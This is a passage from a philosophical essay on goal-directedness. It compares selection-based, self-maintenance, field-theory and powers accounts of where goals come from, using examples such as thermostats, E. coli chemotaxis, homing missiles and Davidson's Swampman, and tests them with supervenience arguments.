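If the five states shared a physical property that determined where the animals went, all five would succeed or fail together, and the chance of all five succeeding would still be 1 in 10. Treating the states as independent would then make the coincidence look far greater than it is.

Papineau argues that Fodor's view that the laws of the special sciences have exceptions does not solve the problem, because even a tendency would be puzzling. In the example, the chance that at least four of the five animals go towards the food is 5 × (1/10)⁴ × (9/10) + (1/10)⁵, or about 1 in 2,200.

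His own solution is that some process selected the states for their effect. Thermostats in domestic water heaters have many physical designs, but they all turn off the heat when the water is hot enough, because people chose them to do that. Vertebrates that breed in a fixed territory have very different ways of driving out intruders, and natural selection favoured each way because it worked. Learning also selects by effect, but within one lifetime, by strengthening whichever nerve pathways lead to certain results. Which pathways it strengthens depends partly on accidents of each person's history, so two people can have different brain states that both make them reach for an ice cream.

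Suppose each animal in the example tries one response after another, each with a 1-in-10 chance of working, and keeps the first that works. After 44 tries, the chance that a given animal has found one is 1 − 0.9⁴⁴, or about 99 per cent. The chance that all five have is about 95 per cent, even though their responses may be physically very different. As Papineau says, selection explains why each animal has some response that gets it to the food. It does not explain why any particular response does so, because that depends on the response's physical details.

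The selecting process might itself have different realisers, which would raise the puzzle again. Papineau imagines animals that have learned to like bananas and find their own ways of getting them down from trees. Their desire for bananas guides what they learn next, but it may have a different realiser in each animal. He explains the desires by an inborn response to pleasure and pain that is physically the same throughout a species. If that response differs physically between species, he explains it by natural selection. He holds that this series of explanations must end in a process with a single physical explanation, since otherwise the shared result would remain a coincidence.

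Papineau infers that where nothing has selected the realisers, as in chemistry or meteorology, the higher-level categories will be reducible. He discusses one of Fodor's examples, Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Different kinds of good money have no physical property in common, but the law holds because people spend money they distrust and keep money they trust. It is therefore reducible to psychology, though not to physics.

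Godman (2014), in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It*, objects that selection ensures only that things selected for the same effect share that effect. Mark Couch had made a similar point about eyes, which all respond to light but have little else in common. Godman thinks that religions and folk traditions support more predictions because people copy many of their features together. Shepard's curve suggests that selected states can have more in common than she allows, but her objection still limits what we can infer from a goal. If we know that an animal seeks food, we have reason to expect it to get round obstacles to food, but we know little about its memory or senses.

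### When the definition does the selecting

Papineau allows one exception to his puzzle. On one view, a thing is red if it is disposed to look red to normal observers. A ruby and a ripe tomato may look red for different physical reasons, but it is no coincidence that these red things both look red, because we count them as red for looking that way. Similarly, biologists call a trait fit if it promotes survival better than its rivals do, however it does so.

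The exception applies only if the disposition has no common physical cause and no common effects beyond the one that defines it. If something else also identifies the states, such as what produces them, we again need to explain why they have the same effect. Papineau says mental states are like this, because a belief about an ice cream typically comes from seeing one and leads the person to reach for it.

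A test for goals can go wrong by defining states by their results. If an observer defines food-seeking as whatever gets a rat to food, all its realisers will get rats to food, because the definition excludes any that don't. It is better to identify the states by what triggers them, such as the smell of food, and to count those that don't lead to food as well. If physically different states still usually lead to food, the definition can't be the reason.

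### Selection and unlike structures

Papineau uses selection to explain why different realisers lead to the same result. In *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, a reply to Shapiro, Rosenberg (2001) argues that selection also explains why there are different realisers. When two structures have the same effect, selection for that effect doesn't favour either one. Mutation keeps producing new structures, and any that work well enough may survive.

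Competition adds to the variety because a successful trait in one species changes the conditions for its rivals, and some of their responses will perform old functions in new ways. Rosenberg concludes that selection makes different realisers overwhelmingly likely in the long run, though it doesn't guarantee them. In his example, all genes seemed to be made of DNA until biologists discovered viruses whose genes are made of RNA. They later found that prions, the proteins that cause mad cow disease, pass on their shape without DNA or RNA.

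Prions are a weaker example than RNA. Prions and genes are both hereditary only in the very loose sense that both pass something on, and a prion passes on a shape rather than instructions for building an organism. RNA does much the same job as DNA, but the two are so chemically similar that Shapiro could doubt whether the difference matters.

Selection can also keep a structure the same. John Bickle points out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of chemical signals to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. Mutations in the important parts of the proteins involved usually do harm, so selection removes them. Kenneth Aizawa replies that the proteins and the DNA that codes for them still differ between species, but he would have to show that those differences matter to how the chain works. Selection doesn't favour one structure over another when both have the same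 effect, so it allows different realisers but doesn't guarantee them. Whether they appear also depends on which mutations occur and on how much related species have inherited from a common ancestor.

Rosenberg's examples also challenge Papineau, whose series of selecting processes ends with natural selection as a physically uniform process that preserves whatever helps DNA replicate. If selection also works on RNA, and perhaps on prions, it may not be physically uniform. Papineau could answer that it does not need to be, because things that make more copies of themselves become more common by arithmetic alone.

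If both philosophers are right, an observer who identifies states by their trigger and finds that physically different ones all lead to one result has good evidence that something selected them for that result or for something that goes with it. But finding the same realiser in every system is hardly any evidence against selection, because animals can inherit one structure from a common ancestor and factories can make a million copies of one thermostat. Different realisers alone don't show whether evolution, learning or a designer did the selecting.

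## Find where the goal comes from when nobody designed the system

A goal's origin is easiest to understand when somebody designed the system. If an engineer builds a thermostat to keep a room at 20 degrees, the thermostat's goal seems to come from the engineer. Nobody designed bacteria or embryos, so they have no goals if goals always come from designers.

But even a machine can have a goal that no designer intended. Suppose a storm blows a strip of metal into the broken switch of a heater in an abandoned shed. The strip bends as it warms, breaking the circuit at about 20 degrees, and straightens as it cools, closing it again. The shed now stays near 20 degrees through a frost. The strip senses the temperature and controls the heater in the same way as a thermostat from a shop, so anyone who still denies that the shed has a goal must appeal to the strip's past.

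The makers' intention is also not enough to determine a system's goal. The weapon that Tugby describes, following Rosenblueth and Wiener, pursues victims its makers never meant it to pursue. Saying that the weapon is malfunctioning and that its goal is still the intended target fairly describes what the makers wanted, but a person nearby needs to know what the weapon steers towards, and can't learn that from the makers' wishes. Tugby accepts that a homing missile usually depends on human aims, since somebody has to program it and launch it, but he takes this to explain how the missile got its goal, not what having the goal consists in.

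Philosophers have proposed four sources of goals other than a designer: past natural selection, the way a living thing maintains itself, something larger that surrounds the system, and the system's own powers.

### Past selection

A part can owe its existence to what it does. Larry Wright, who used plankton to argue that a behaviour's goal can differ from its function, turned this idea into a definition of function in 1973. The function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

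- X is there because it does Z;
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts pump blood, and animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping meets both conditions of the definition. Hearts also make sounds that help doctors diagnose disease, but the sounds meet only one condition, since people would have hearts even if hearts were silent. The definition covers chairs too, because people keep making chairs of a certain shape when that shape is comfortable.

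In 1976 Christopher Boorse showed that Wright's definition also covers things that have no function. In his example, a hose in a laboratory breaks and leaks chlorine, which knocks out the scientist before he can repair the hose. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the break is there. By Wright's definition, releasing gas is therefore the function of the break.

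The selected-effect theory, which Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and David Papineau developed in the 1980s and early 1990s, avoids this result by requiring a particular kind of history. Earlier hearts pumped blood, pumping helped the animals that had them to survive and reproduce, and their offspring inherited hearts. A heart's function is the effect that helped earlier hearts to spread. The break in the hose has no ancestors, so it has no function. Nor does the theory need a cause in the future, because what explains today's hearts is the beating of past ones. (Papineau also uses selection to explain why physically different states lead to one result.)

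A defender can extend the theory from the functions of parts to the goals of behaviour by saying that a behaviour's goal is the outcome for which selection favoured it. This deals well with failure, which was the main difficulty for Nagel's theory. If cats crouch at holes because crouching brought their ancestors prey, then the cat at the empty mousehole is crouching to catch prey. The theory also explains why failures count as failures. Tugby compares a badly diseased heart with a wooden spoon. Neither can pump blood, but only the heart is defective. A defender can explain the difference by saying that hearts, unlike spoons, exist because earlier hearts pumped blood.

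The history may leave the goal vague. If crouching helped the cat's ancestors catch both mice and birds, the history supports "prey" as the goal but not "mouse". The history can also give an answer that Wright would have rejected. If a behaviour's goal is whatever selection favoured it for, the goal of his plankton is the benefit they get rather than constant light. His distinction between goals and functions would then disappear.

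The usual objection is that when organisms put old parts to new uses, the theory seems to assign those parts their old functions instead of their present ones. Sea turtles, for example, dig nests for their eggs with flippers that presumably evolved for swimming. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba drew attention to such cases in 1982, and discussed the possibility that the large feathers on birds' forelimbs first spread because they helped birds catch insects. The theory also seems to give functions to parts that no longer do anything, such as the eyes of some fish that live in darkness.

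In 1994 Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that only recent selection should count towards a trait's function. A turtle that digs badly loses eggs, so selection has probably been maintaining the ability to dig, whatever flippers were for originally. Selection stopped maintaining the fish's eyes long ago. The proposal handles both kinds of case, but not the first turtle to dig a nest. Robert Cummins had pointed out in 1975 that selection only weeds out traits that work badly, so a trait has to be useful before selection can favour it. The first nest was as useful to its eggs as any later one, but on this theory digging it had no function because selection had not yet favoured digging.

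Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, make a broader version of this complaint. Selection requires organisms that can already keep themselves alive, and Mossio and Bich think this ability is itself goal-directed. In their view, a theory based only on ancestry leaves out this ability and so makes teleology an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effects. They add that the goal would then belong to the lineage of ancestors and descendants, and admit that people don't usually speak of lineages as having goals.

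A defender can reply that the theory answers why a trait is there, which Justin Garson distinguishes from what the trait does. Selection is plainly a good answer to that question, but a defender who says this concedes that something else must explain what directs a turtle today.

### Self-maintenance

Mossio and Bich look for that explanation in the present organism. The heart's contractions circulate the blood, and the blood supplies the organs, including the heart. If the heart stops, it soon decays along with the rest of the body. The organism therefore helps, by its own activity, to produce the conditions it needs to exist, and Mossio and Bich identify these conditions with its goal. The heart's beating now keeps it alive later, so no effect comes before its cause. A knife also has a purpose, but cutting bread does nothing to keep the knife in existence, so its purpose has to come from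 the people who make and use it.

They do not count every causal circle as a goal. In the water cycle, the Sun evaporates seawater, the vapour falls as rain, and rivers return it to the sea. Each stage leads to the next, but the Sun's heat, gravity and the shape of the land determine how the water moves, and the cycle does little to maintain any of them. Mossio and Bich require the system to produce its own constraints, which are structures that channel flows of matter and energy. A blood vessel is a constraint because it directs the blood without turning into blood. In an organism many constraints depend on one another, as the vessels depend on the heart and the heart on the vessels. Mossio and Bich call this mutual dependence closure. (Tugby is more generous and thinks that the water cycle may well be goal-directed.)

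The account is most convincing for functions inside a body. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain that the heart's function is to pump because the other organs rely on its pumping, and that this reliance also determines how fast it should pump. Likewise, a person who has not breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster. An observer can work out these requirements from the state of the body, without knowing how it evolved.

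Some much simpler things also seem to maintain themselves. Oil heated from below in a pan can form a regular pattern of rising and sinking currents, and the pattern channels the flow that keeps it going. Theorists disagree about whether such a pattern constrains itself in the relevant sense. Mossio and Bich leave the question open but accept that if the pattern does, there are goals outside biology. They think full closure is unlikely outside biology, because anything with so many interdependent parts would presumably be alive, or nearly so.

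A more damaging objection is that organisms do many things that don't keep them alive. Pacific salmon swim upstream, spawn and die. A defender can count parents and offspring as one larger system that maintains itself by reproducing, but then the goal belongs to something very like a lineage, and Mossio and Bich had criticized the selected-effect theory for that same result. The account also implies that the heated room has no goal of its own, since the heater does nothing to keep itself in existence. Any goal the room has must come from its users, so on this account the shed that a storm turned into a thermostat has no goal, because it has no users.

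Bich later revised the account in *Organisational teleology 2.0* (2024), which grounds biological purposiveness in regulatory control. An organism regulates itself when some of its parts respond to conditions by changing what other parts do. *E. coli*, for example, makes large amounts of the enzymes that digest milk sugar only when milk sugar is present and glucose, which it prefers, is scarce. Requiring such control would exclude the currents in the oil, which can't switch to another source of heat when someone turns off the stove. It would also bring self-maintenance closer to persistence, because a system that regulates itself compensates for disturbances by changing something inside itself. But it wouldn't explain the salmon, which regulates itself well until it spawns and then dies.

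Barandiaran and Rama propose that behaviour has something of its own to maintain. A habit can sustain itself because repeating an action makes it easier to repeat. They say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but a web of habits that depend on one another can form an identity that the person's actions support or undermine. On this view, a smoker's behaviour can maintain a way of life while it damages the smoker's lungs.

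They also need to say what a particular goal is. A popular idea is that a goal is an attractor, a state that a system settles into from many starting points, as the marble settles at the bottom of the bowl. Barandiaran and Rama object that an agent could then never fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal, and that the ultimate goal of every living thing would be death. Goals also stop attracting us once we reach them, whereas the marble stays at the bottom of the bowl.

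They propose instead that a goal is a temporary constraint on how the agent uses its habits. In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. She finds none in the refrigerator or the pantry, tries a shop that doesn't have her brand, and gets it at a café. The glass isn't in the cabinet, but she finds it by the sink. Each place she tries is a means to a larger goal, and when one fails she moves to another. If they all failed, the larger goal would fail too, and she would have to find another way to feel at home at the party.

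Barandiaran and Rama set three requirements, which rule out blindly repeating the same movement. The agent must start the behaviour in relation to a goal. While acting, it must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. How it stops must also depend on the goal, so that it moves on after success and tries again, adjusts or gives up after failure.

These requirements improve on persistence because they include stopping. They fit Steve, who counts blades of grass for no reason, if he finds his place again after an interruption and stops at the edge of the lawn. What self-maintenance adds in his case is less clear. An observer can tell when a body has died much more easily than when a web of habits has broken down, and almost any repeated action strengthens some habit. Barandiaran and Rama can answer that failing at one goal usually disrupts others, as the missing ginger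 ale could have spoiled the party. But counting the grass is still a goal, even though it seems unconnected to anything else.

### Something larger around the system

Young sunflowers turn to follow the Sun. Their cells contain the machinery that bends the stem, but Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, argue that the direction comes from sunlight, not from this machinery. They report that sunflowers in greenhouses with a fixed light stop turning from east to west.

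This is an example of field theory, which McShea proposed in 2012. According to the theory, a goal-directed thing is plastic and persistent because it is inside something larger that guides it. A torpedo that a current has pushed off course can turn back towards a ship as long as it is still within range of the ship's sound. Some sea turtles use the Earth's magnetic field to find the beach where they hatched. Babcock and McShea distinguish guidance from mechanism. The torpedo needs its electronics to turn, but they contain no information about where the ship is.

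Aristotle thought that a bed gets its end from the carpenter, who is outside it, whereas an oak has an end of its own. Babcock and McShea argue that his account of artefacts nearly fits everything. In their version, the outside direction can come from light, sound or chemicals, so no carpenter is needed. They hope this will make teleology acceptable to biologists who distrust mysterious inner natures.

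Genes are a harder case because they seem to direct an embryo from within. Babcock and McShea respond by comparing an embryo to a self-driving car. If the car had no map or satellite positioning, only a list of every turn of the steering wheel for every possible trip, one early error would ruin the rest of the journey. An embryo would be just as fragile if each cell carried a complete list of its future movements. Babcock and McShea argue that chemical gradients spanning much of the embryo guide the cells instead. Genes help to produce these gradients, but no gene contains a plan of a backbone.

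The analogy supports the claim that cells need information from their surroundings, but not the claim that guidance never comes from within. A car can store its map on board. Satellite signals help it find its position, but the destination is in its memory, so two cars side by side can receive the same signals and drive to different towns. Sunflowers also turn back towards the east during the night, when there is no sunlight to direct them. Babcock and McShea accept that the plants have an internal clock. They could add that earlier days of sunlight set it, but during the night the information is in the plant.

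The same field can also guide an organism in opposite directions. Babcock and McShea consider an organism that swims towards light when young and away from it later, after a gene switches. They say this involves two goal-directed systems. Light guides the organism, and a chemical field inside the organism probably guides the switch. Even if they are right about the switch, the light is the same before and after, so it doesn't determine whether the organism's goal is to reach the light or to escape it.

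It is also hard to say what counts as a field. Babcock and McShea allow any physical structure that surrounds smaller things. A balloon's wall is a field for the gas molecules inside, and the customs and laws that govern paying for chewing gum are a field for the customer. They even treat a person's intentions as a field that surrounds and guides conscious thought. They say this is consistent with neuroscience but admit that little is known. However, the usual models of the brain do not place thoughts physically inside intentions.

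Everything is in a field, so being in one is no evidence of a goal. Babcock and McShea agree that fields are everywhere and say that only those that direct what is inside them matter to teleology. They present field theory as a regularity rather than a definition. When a system is plastic and persistent, they say, something larger turns out to be guiding it. This claim is reasonable, and it is useful because it gives an experimenter something to look for. But to test it, the experimenter must be able to find a case where nothing larger is responsible, and a broader notion of a field makes that harder. For example, when the guiding gradients lie inside the embryo, Babcock and McShea say that natural selection shaped them and that selection is itself an ecological field around the species.

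### Powers

Salt is soluble even if it stays dry forever. Tugby thinks solubility is a power, a real property that the salt has now and that is directed at dissolving. Some philosophers hold instead that properties are inert and that external laws of nature determine what things do. Tugby proposes that many goals are powers of whole systems. On this view, these goals are part of what a system is like now, and they do not reduce to anything that lacks direction.

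He adopts Nick Kroll's 2017 analysis, on which being disposed to do something in certain conditions means being in a state directed at an end, which is doing that thing in those conditions. When the conditions arise, the thing either does it at once or begins a process that would reach that end if nothing interrupted it. For example, a sugar lump in a cup of tea is dissolving even if someone lifts it out after a second.

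This account is best at handling failure. Ehring's bird of prey, which usually wounds its victims instead of killing them, can have the power to kill as long as it has the right anatomy and psychology. The account also covers inactive systems. A heat-seeking missile in storage isn't seeking anything, but it already has the power that will direct it after launch.

Kodaj's objection to earlier accounts of this kind also applies here. If powers are directed at ends, an electron seems to have the goal of repelling its neighbours. George Molnar, an earlier defender of powers, went further and held that powers are a physical form of intentionality, the "aboutness" of thoughts. Tugby rejects this because a belief can be about a thing without helping to cause it, whereas a power produces its effect when the conditions are right.

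Tugby replies to the objection by distinguishing ends from goals. He says that all powers are directed at ends, but only plastic and persistent powers of complex systems are directed at goals, which excludes the electron. But he is then relying on plasticity and persistence to separate the rat from the electron, as Nagel did, and he faces the same question of where to draw the line.

Powers are supposed to add a fact about which goal a failing system has. Tugby says the goal is whatever the system's characteristic powers are directed at. This doesn't settle much when a system has several such powers. Scheffler's cat has the power to catch mice and the power to reach cream. Tugby discusses a similar case, a doctor who knows how to heal and could also use her skills to murder. He says that because she is benevolent, only the power to heal is immediately available to her, and she would have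 to change radically to acquire the power to murder. That sounds right, but benevolence is already a matter of what she aims at, so the power seems to get its direction from her goals, not the other way round.

Another puzzle is how anything can be directed at what never happens. David Armstrong objected that an unused power would point to something that doesn't exist. Tugby answers that it points to a type of event, such as dissolving, and that types exist even if nothing of the type ever occurs. He therefore has to agree with Plato that types exist independently of physical things, which many who believe in powers don't accept. This view lets him say that someone can have the goal of travelling faster than light. But he doubts that there are types for logically impossible outcomes, so a mathematician's goal of proving a false conjecture may need a different explanation. Tugby leaves open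 whether such cases exist, but they surely do, since mathematicians can't always know beforehand which conjectures are true.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

An *E. coli* cell swimming in water with more sugar at one end compares the current sugar concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago. When the level is rising, it delays its next random tumble, so over many runs it drifts towards the sugar.

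The cell can count as goal-directed on all four accounts, but for different reasons. On one account, it is goal-directed because past cells that behaved this way got more food and divided more often. On another, it is goal-directed because sugar supplies the energy it uses to rebuild itself, including the filaments it swims with. On a third, the reason is that the gradient is a field larger than the cell, and Babcock and McShea use it as an example. On the fourth, the reason is that the cell has a power to climb gradients, which is plastic and at least weakly persistent.

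The reasons lead to different verdicts when the chemical is useless. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* also swims towards some substances it can't digest, including a close relative of the sugar galactose. The cell has failed by the selected-effect theory, because ancestors that swam this way spread by reaching food. It has also failed by the self-maintenance account, because it has spent energy and gained none. But the useless chemical forms as good a gradient as sugar does, so field theory gives no reason to call the swim a failure, unless Babcock and McShea include the ecological field in which the species evolved. The powers account could support either verdict. The cell has fully exercised a power to swim towards whatever fits its receptors, but if it also has a power to find food, it has not exercised that one successfully.

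If someone stirs the water until the sugar concentration is the same everywhere, the cell still runs and tumbles, but in no particular direction. Field theory implies that it has stopped pursuing sugar, because there is no gradient to guide it. Tugby can say that the cell keeps its power to climb but isn't using it. The case is like that of the cat at the empty mousehole, and Tugby's description seems better, because the cell will start climbing as soon as someone adds sugar at one end. A repellent gradient supports the same judgement, since the cell swims down it even when it has exactly the same shape as the sugar gradient. The gradient supplies the direction of the slope, but the cell's receptors and their connections determine whether it swims up or down.

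The selected-effect theory and the self-maintenance account also disagree about the first cell that could swim up a sugar gradient. Its swimming had a goal under the self-maintenance account, because the cell fed itself that way. Under the selected-effect theory, it had no goal, because no ancestor had ever fed itself that way, but the swimming of its distant descendants would have one, even if they swam identically, with the same machinery and in the same gradient.

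## Test whether the goal depends on more than the system's own parts

On the selected-effect theory, a system's goal depends on its past, which a complete description of its parts leaves out. The theory implies that the first cell to swim up a sugar gradient had no goal and that an identical descendant has one, though nobody could discover the difference by examining the two cells. Other theories imply that a description of the parts is enough, or that it leaves out the surroundings instead of the past.

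### Local, wide, historical and global

The base on which a goal supervenes can be small or large:

- **Local supervenience:** no difference in goal without a difference in the system's present parts, their states or their arrangement.
- **Wide supervenience:** no difference in goal without a difference in those things or in the system's present surroundings.
- **Historical supervenience:** no difference in goal without a difference in the system's present make-up or in its past, including its ancestors' past.
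- **Global supervenience:** no difference in which things have which goals without a physical difference somewhere in the whole world, past or present.

A coin has properties of all four kinds. Its mass depends only on the metal in it. Its weight is wide, because the same coin would weigh less on the Moon. Whether it is genuine depends on who minted it, since a forgery could in principle match it atom for atom. Whether it is the last of its kind depends on every other coin in existence.

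A property that supervenes on one base also supervenes on any larger base that includes it. The coin's mass supervenes on its metal, so it also supervenes, trivially, on its metal and the weather together. A goal therefore depends on something outside the system only if it supervenes on a larger base but not on the system alone.

Global supervenience is too weak to be much use alone, because it compares only whole worlds. *The Non-Reductionist's Troubles with Supervenience* (Francescotti, 1998) gives the example of a world just like ours except for one extra ammonia molecule in Saturn's rings. Because the two worlds differ physically, global supervenience puts no limit on how else they differ. Jaegwon Kim, who raised this problem about minds, proposed a stronger relation, in which anything with the higher-level property must also have some base property that guarantees the higher-level property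 in everything that has the base property, in any possible world. In the weak version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Supervenience*, the guarantee holds only among things in the same world.

Comparing a real rat with an imaginary duplicate requires strong supervenience, because weak supervenience allows the duplicate to have any goal or none. The duplicate should obey our laws of nature, because a heater might not heat a room under different ones. The base for strong supervenience can be limited to the thing's own parts (local), or it can also include its relations to its surroundings (wide) or its past (historical).

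### Wholes and other circumstances

Saying that a goal isn't in any of the parts may mean only that it belongs to the whole. No molecule has a temperature, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* points out, but the temperature of a gas depends only on its molecules. In the regulated room, neither the heater nor the thermometer alone has the goal of keeping the air near 20 degrees. Cutting the wire between them stops the regulation, but the heater, the thermometer and the wire are all inside the system, so this dependence on arrangement is local.

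Whether a goal depends on anything outside a system changes with where we draw the system's boundary. Francescotti imagines a nerve event that constitutes someone's belief that koalas make good pets. The same type of event could have constituted a desire to visit Milan if it had been related differently to the person's other nerve events, perceptions and behaviour. The belief is non-local relative to the event, because the event's own physical features don't determine which mental state it constitutes, but it may be local relative to the whole person. An observer must therefore keep to one boundary throughout the test.

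Goals also involve what a system would do in circumstances that never arise, but this can depend on the system's own parts alone. *Teleological Dispositions* gives the example of a fragile vase that melts without ever breaking. The vase was fragile because it would have broken if someone had struck it, and an exact copy in a padded box would be just as fragile. Likewise, even on a mild day, the regulated room's heater and thermometer are connected so that the heater would give more heat in a frost.

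A definition based on what a system would do is wide only if the system's actual surroundings determine which circumstances count. For example, a crouching cat and its exact copy in another house must get the same score on a fixed list of imagined situations, but their scores can differ if we weight each situation by how likely it is where each cat lives.

### Keep the inside, change the outside

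In the duplicate test, we take a system whose goal seems clear and imagine a second system with the same parts, in the same states and arrangement, and under the same laws, but with either different surroundings or a different past. If the two systems have different goals, local supervenience fails and the supervenience base must include whatever we changed. If they have the same goal, we learn only that this particular change doesn't affect it.

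We have to compare the duplicates before the outside change alters anything inside them. Someone who turns a thermostat's dial from 20 to 15 changes the goal temperature from outside by changing one of the thermostat's parts. This ordinary causal influence is compatible with local supervenience.

A heat-seeking missile closing on an aircraft could, for an instant, be in the same internal state if the sky were empty, with its fins still turning towards where its sensor registered heat. If its goal was to hit a source of heat, it would seem to have that goal still, since it would turn towards one that came within range. If its goal was to hit that particular aircraft, it is less clear whether it would still have that goal. Two identical missiles could be chasing different aircraft, and nothing inside either would determine which aircraft was its target. The particular target can therefore depend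 on more than the missile's own parts, even if the general goal does not.

The four accounts of where goals come from disagree even about the general goal. Babcock and McShea hold that something larger guides a goal-directed system, so the missile seems to lose its direction without the heat. Tugby thinks a missile in storage already has the power to seek heat, so he could say the missile in the empty sky still has that power but can't exercise it. Moving the missile doesn't change its past, so a selected-effect theorist who counts the engineers' choices as selection should say its goal is unchanged. On the self-maintenance account, the missile never had a goal of its own, and neither does the heated room.

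Philosophers use Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment to change only a system's past. In the version in *On the Status of Teleological Discourse* (Kertész, 2023), a wildly improbable coincidence of quantum events creates a creature in a swamp with all the biological features of a human being but no parents or ancestors. Suppose that he is hungry and sees a sandwich on the far bank. He walks round the water, climbs a fence and eats the sandwich, just as an ordinary person would.

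Kertész uses the Swampman case against the selected-effect theory. The theory implies that Swampman's heart does not have the function of pumping blood, because he has no ancestors whose hearts pumped it. If goals also come from selection, he wasn't walking in order to get the sandwich. Counting learning as a kind of selection doesn't help, because Swampman has never learned anything.

A defender might answer that a theory of real hearts needn't fit imaginary ones. Kertész replies that Swampman resembles something real, a new mutation that works well in the first organism to have it. This is a good reply about the new trait's function but a less convincing one about goals. Almost everything else about the mutant has a long history, so a defender can say that the mutant seeks food for the usual reasons and that the new trait happens to help. On this view, only a creature with no history at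 all would lack goals.

On the self-maintenance account, Swampman has goals because his organs keep one another going. When he acquires these goals depends on whether the account requires a system to have produced its own parts. If it does, he has no goals until his body has begun to rebuild itself, because his body didn't produce the heart he starts with. Even this account would then depend a little on history. If the account requires only that his organs are now working to maintain one another, he has goals almost at once.

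The smell of food guides Swampman as it would anyone else, and he has the same powers as an ordinary person. Field theory and the powers account therefore both imply that he was trying to get the sandwich.

| Source of goals | Missile moved to an empty sky | Swampman | What the goal depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past selection | Keeps its goal if engineers' choices count as selection; otherwise never had one | Has no goals | The past |
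| Self-maintenance | Never had a goal of its own | Has goals, perhaps after a delay | Present organisation, perhaps with some recent past |
| Something larger | Loses its goal | Has goals | Present surroundings |
| Powers | Keeps its goal | Has goals | Present state of the whole system |

Kertész himself draws the conclusions about Swampman for the past-selection and self-maintenance accounts. The other conclusions follow from what each account implies about similar cases, and the accounts' defenders might dispute some of them. For example, Babcock and McShea could say that a missile between targets is still guided in some broader way.

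Nagel's theory has the same implications as the powers account in both cases, since neither change affects how the system's parts respond to one another. The abandoned shed that a storm turned into a thermostat is a simpler version of the Swampman case. Swampman would pass every test for plasticity and persistence that an ordinary person passes. A selected-effect theorist must therefore say either that the tests can't establish that a system has a goal or that history is needed for something narrower, such as deciding what counts as a malfunction.

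### Beavers, handshakes and the edge of the system

Rose and Schaffer (2017), in *Folk Mereology is Teleological*, argue that people's sense of purpose affects their judgements about whether several things make up a single object. Their examples include two people shaking hands, and a plate, a knife and a fork. Some philosophers conclude that we should distrust these judgements because they come from an outdated view of nature.

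Kertész and Kodaj (2023), in *In defense of teleological intuitions*, answer that the judgements could be true. They rely on a version of the self-maintenance account that they call the organismic view. On this view, the parts of an organism depend on one another in a circle, because each contributes to the boundary conditions of some other parts and of the whole. Mossio and Bich call these conditions constraints.

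Kertész and Kodaj think that this makes teleological judgements about living things true, and that the view can be extended to societies and artefacts. In a note, they say that during a handshake each person is an external organ of the other.

Kertész argues that teleology can be identified with this circular organisation even though organisms maintain themselves in very different physical ways, because he considers those differences irrelevant to whether an organism is teleological. He compares this to identifying a gas's temperature with the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Like Kim, he allows that different kinds of system may need separate identifications. He doesn't claim that the organisational theory is correct, only that if it is, talk of purposes refers to something real.

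The comparison with temperature has limits. Kertész admits that physicists can average over molecules because they are much alike, whereas an organism's parts do different jobs, but he doesn't think this prevents the reduction. A more serious difficulty is that the organisation he describes doesn't determine which goal a system has. A rat looking for food and a rat looking for water both have this circular, self-maintaining organisation, so we would need further facts to know what each was looking for.

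Whether the account makes teleology local depends on what counts as part of the organism. Kertész holds that a part's function is a relation between the part and the system, but is intrinsic to the system as a whole. He suggests that a beaver's dam could belong to such a system, because the beaver keeps repairing it and it helps keep the beaver alive. An abandoned dam no longer has a function. Two identical dams could therefore differ in function because only one has a beaver. The function is local to the beaver and dam together, but not to the dam alone.

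This is sensible for a beaver and its dam, but the handshake example extends it to other people. If another person can become someone's organ for a few seconds, then perhaps almost anything a living thing uses can become its organ too. The claim that purposes are intrinsic to a system would then be true only because we had redrawn the system's boundary to include whatever its purposes depended on.

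Kertész also argues that people evolved to see purposes because it helped them recognise animals and predict their behaviour. Failing to notice a bear is far more dangerous than mistaking a boulder for one, so he expects many false alarms. He cites experiments in which people accepted more unwarranted purposes when they had to answer quickly and fewer when they had more education, which suggests that people can correct the bias. However, infants and adults also attribute goals to rectangles that move in varied enough ways. People therefore seem to respond to behaviour, whether or not the thing maintains itself, which fits Nagel's theory at least as well as Kertész's.

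### Goals that reduce to nothing else

Kodaj's own definition of irreducible teleology, which he calls "spooky", is far more demanding than the view he defends with Kertész. It requires that the system's disposition to reach G not reduce to the properties of the system's parts or of anything distinct from the system.

A goal that fails local supervenience can still reduce to the system's parts together with facts outside the system. If Swampman has no goals because he has no ancestors, then having a goal consists partly in facts about ancestors, which are distinct from the system. Kodaj rejects divine plans as a model of spooky teleology for a similar reason. If a god merely arranged machines to serve his purposes, the teleology would supervene on his will and would not belong to the machines. But if a god created a plant that was directed at an end by its own nature, Kodaj would count that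 directedness as the plant's own, even though it had an outside cause.

Taken literally, Kodaj's definition is too broad. A coin's weight depends on both its mass and the planet it is on, so it reduces to the two together but to neither alone. A goal could depend on a system's parts and surroundings in the same way, and it would then satisfy the definition without being mysterious. Kodaj plainly doesn't want to include such cases, and he could exclude them by adding "or to both together".

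Irreducible goals don't have to be non-local either. Supervenience concerns which properties vary together, and as Francescotti notes, it doesn't explain why they do. Two rats with identical parts might always have the same goal because, as Nagel held, having that goal is nothing more than having parts that work together in a certain way. Or a basic law of nature might give a rat a further, irreducible property whenever its parts are arranged that way. Duplicate rats would have the same goals in both cases, so the duplicate test can't distinguish them.

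Francescotti argues that physicalists, who believe that everything is physical, can't easily accept supervenience while rejecting reduction. Many atomic structures can realise the same density, yet any two objects with the same ratio of mass to volume have the same density. Similarly, many kinds of nerve event might constitute one mental state, but events in the right causal relations would guarantee that state. If we can specify such relations for a goal, we have a good candidate for what the goal reduces to. Kodaj could reply that a guarantee isn't an identity, especially if it comes from a basic law, but he would then be giving up physicalism. He expects most physicalists to reject spooky teleology anyway.

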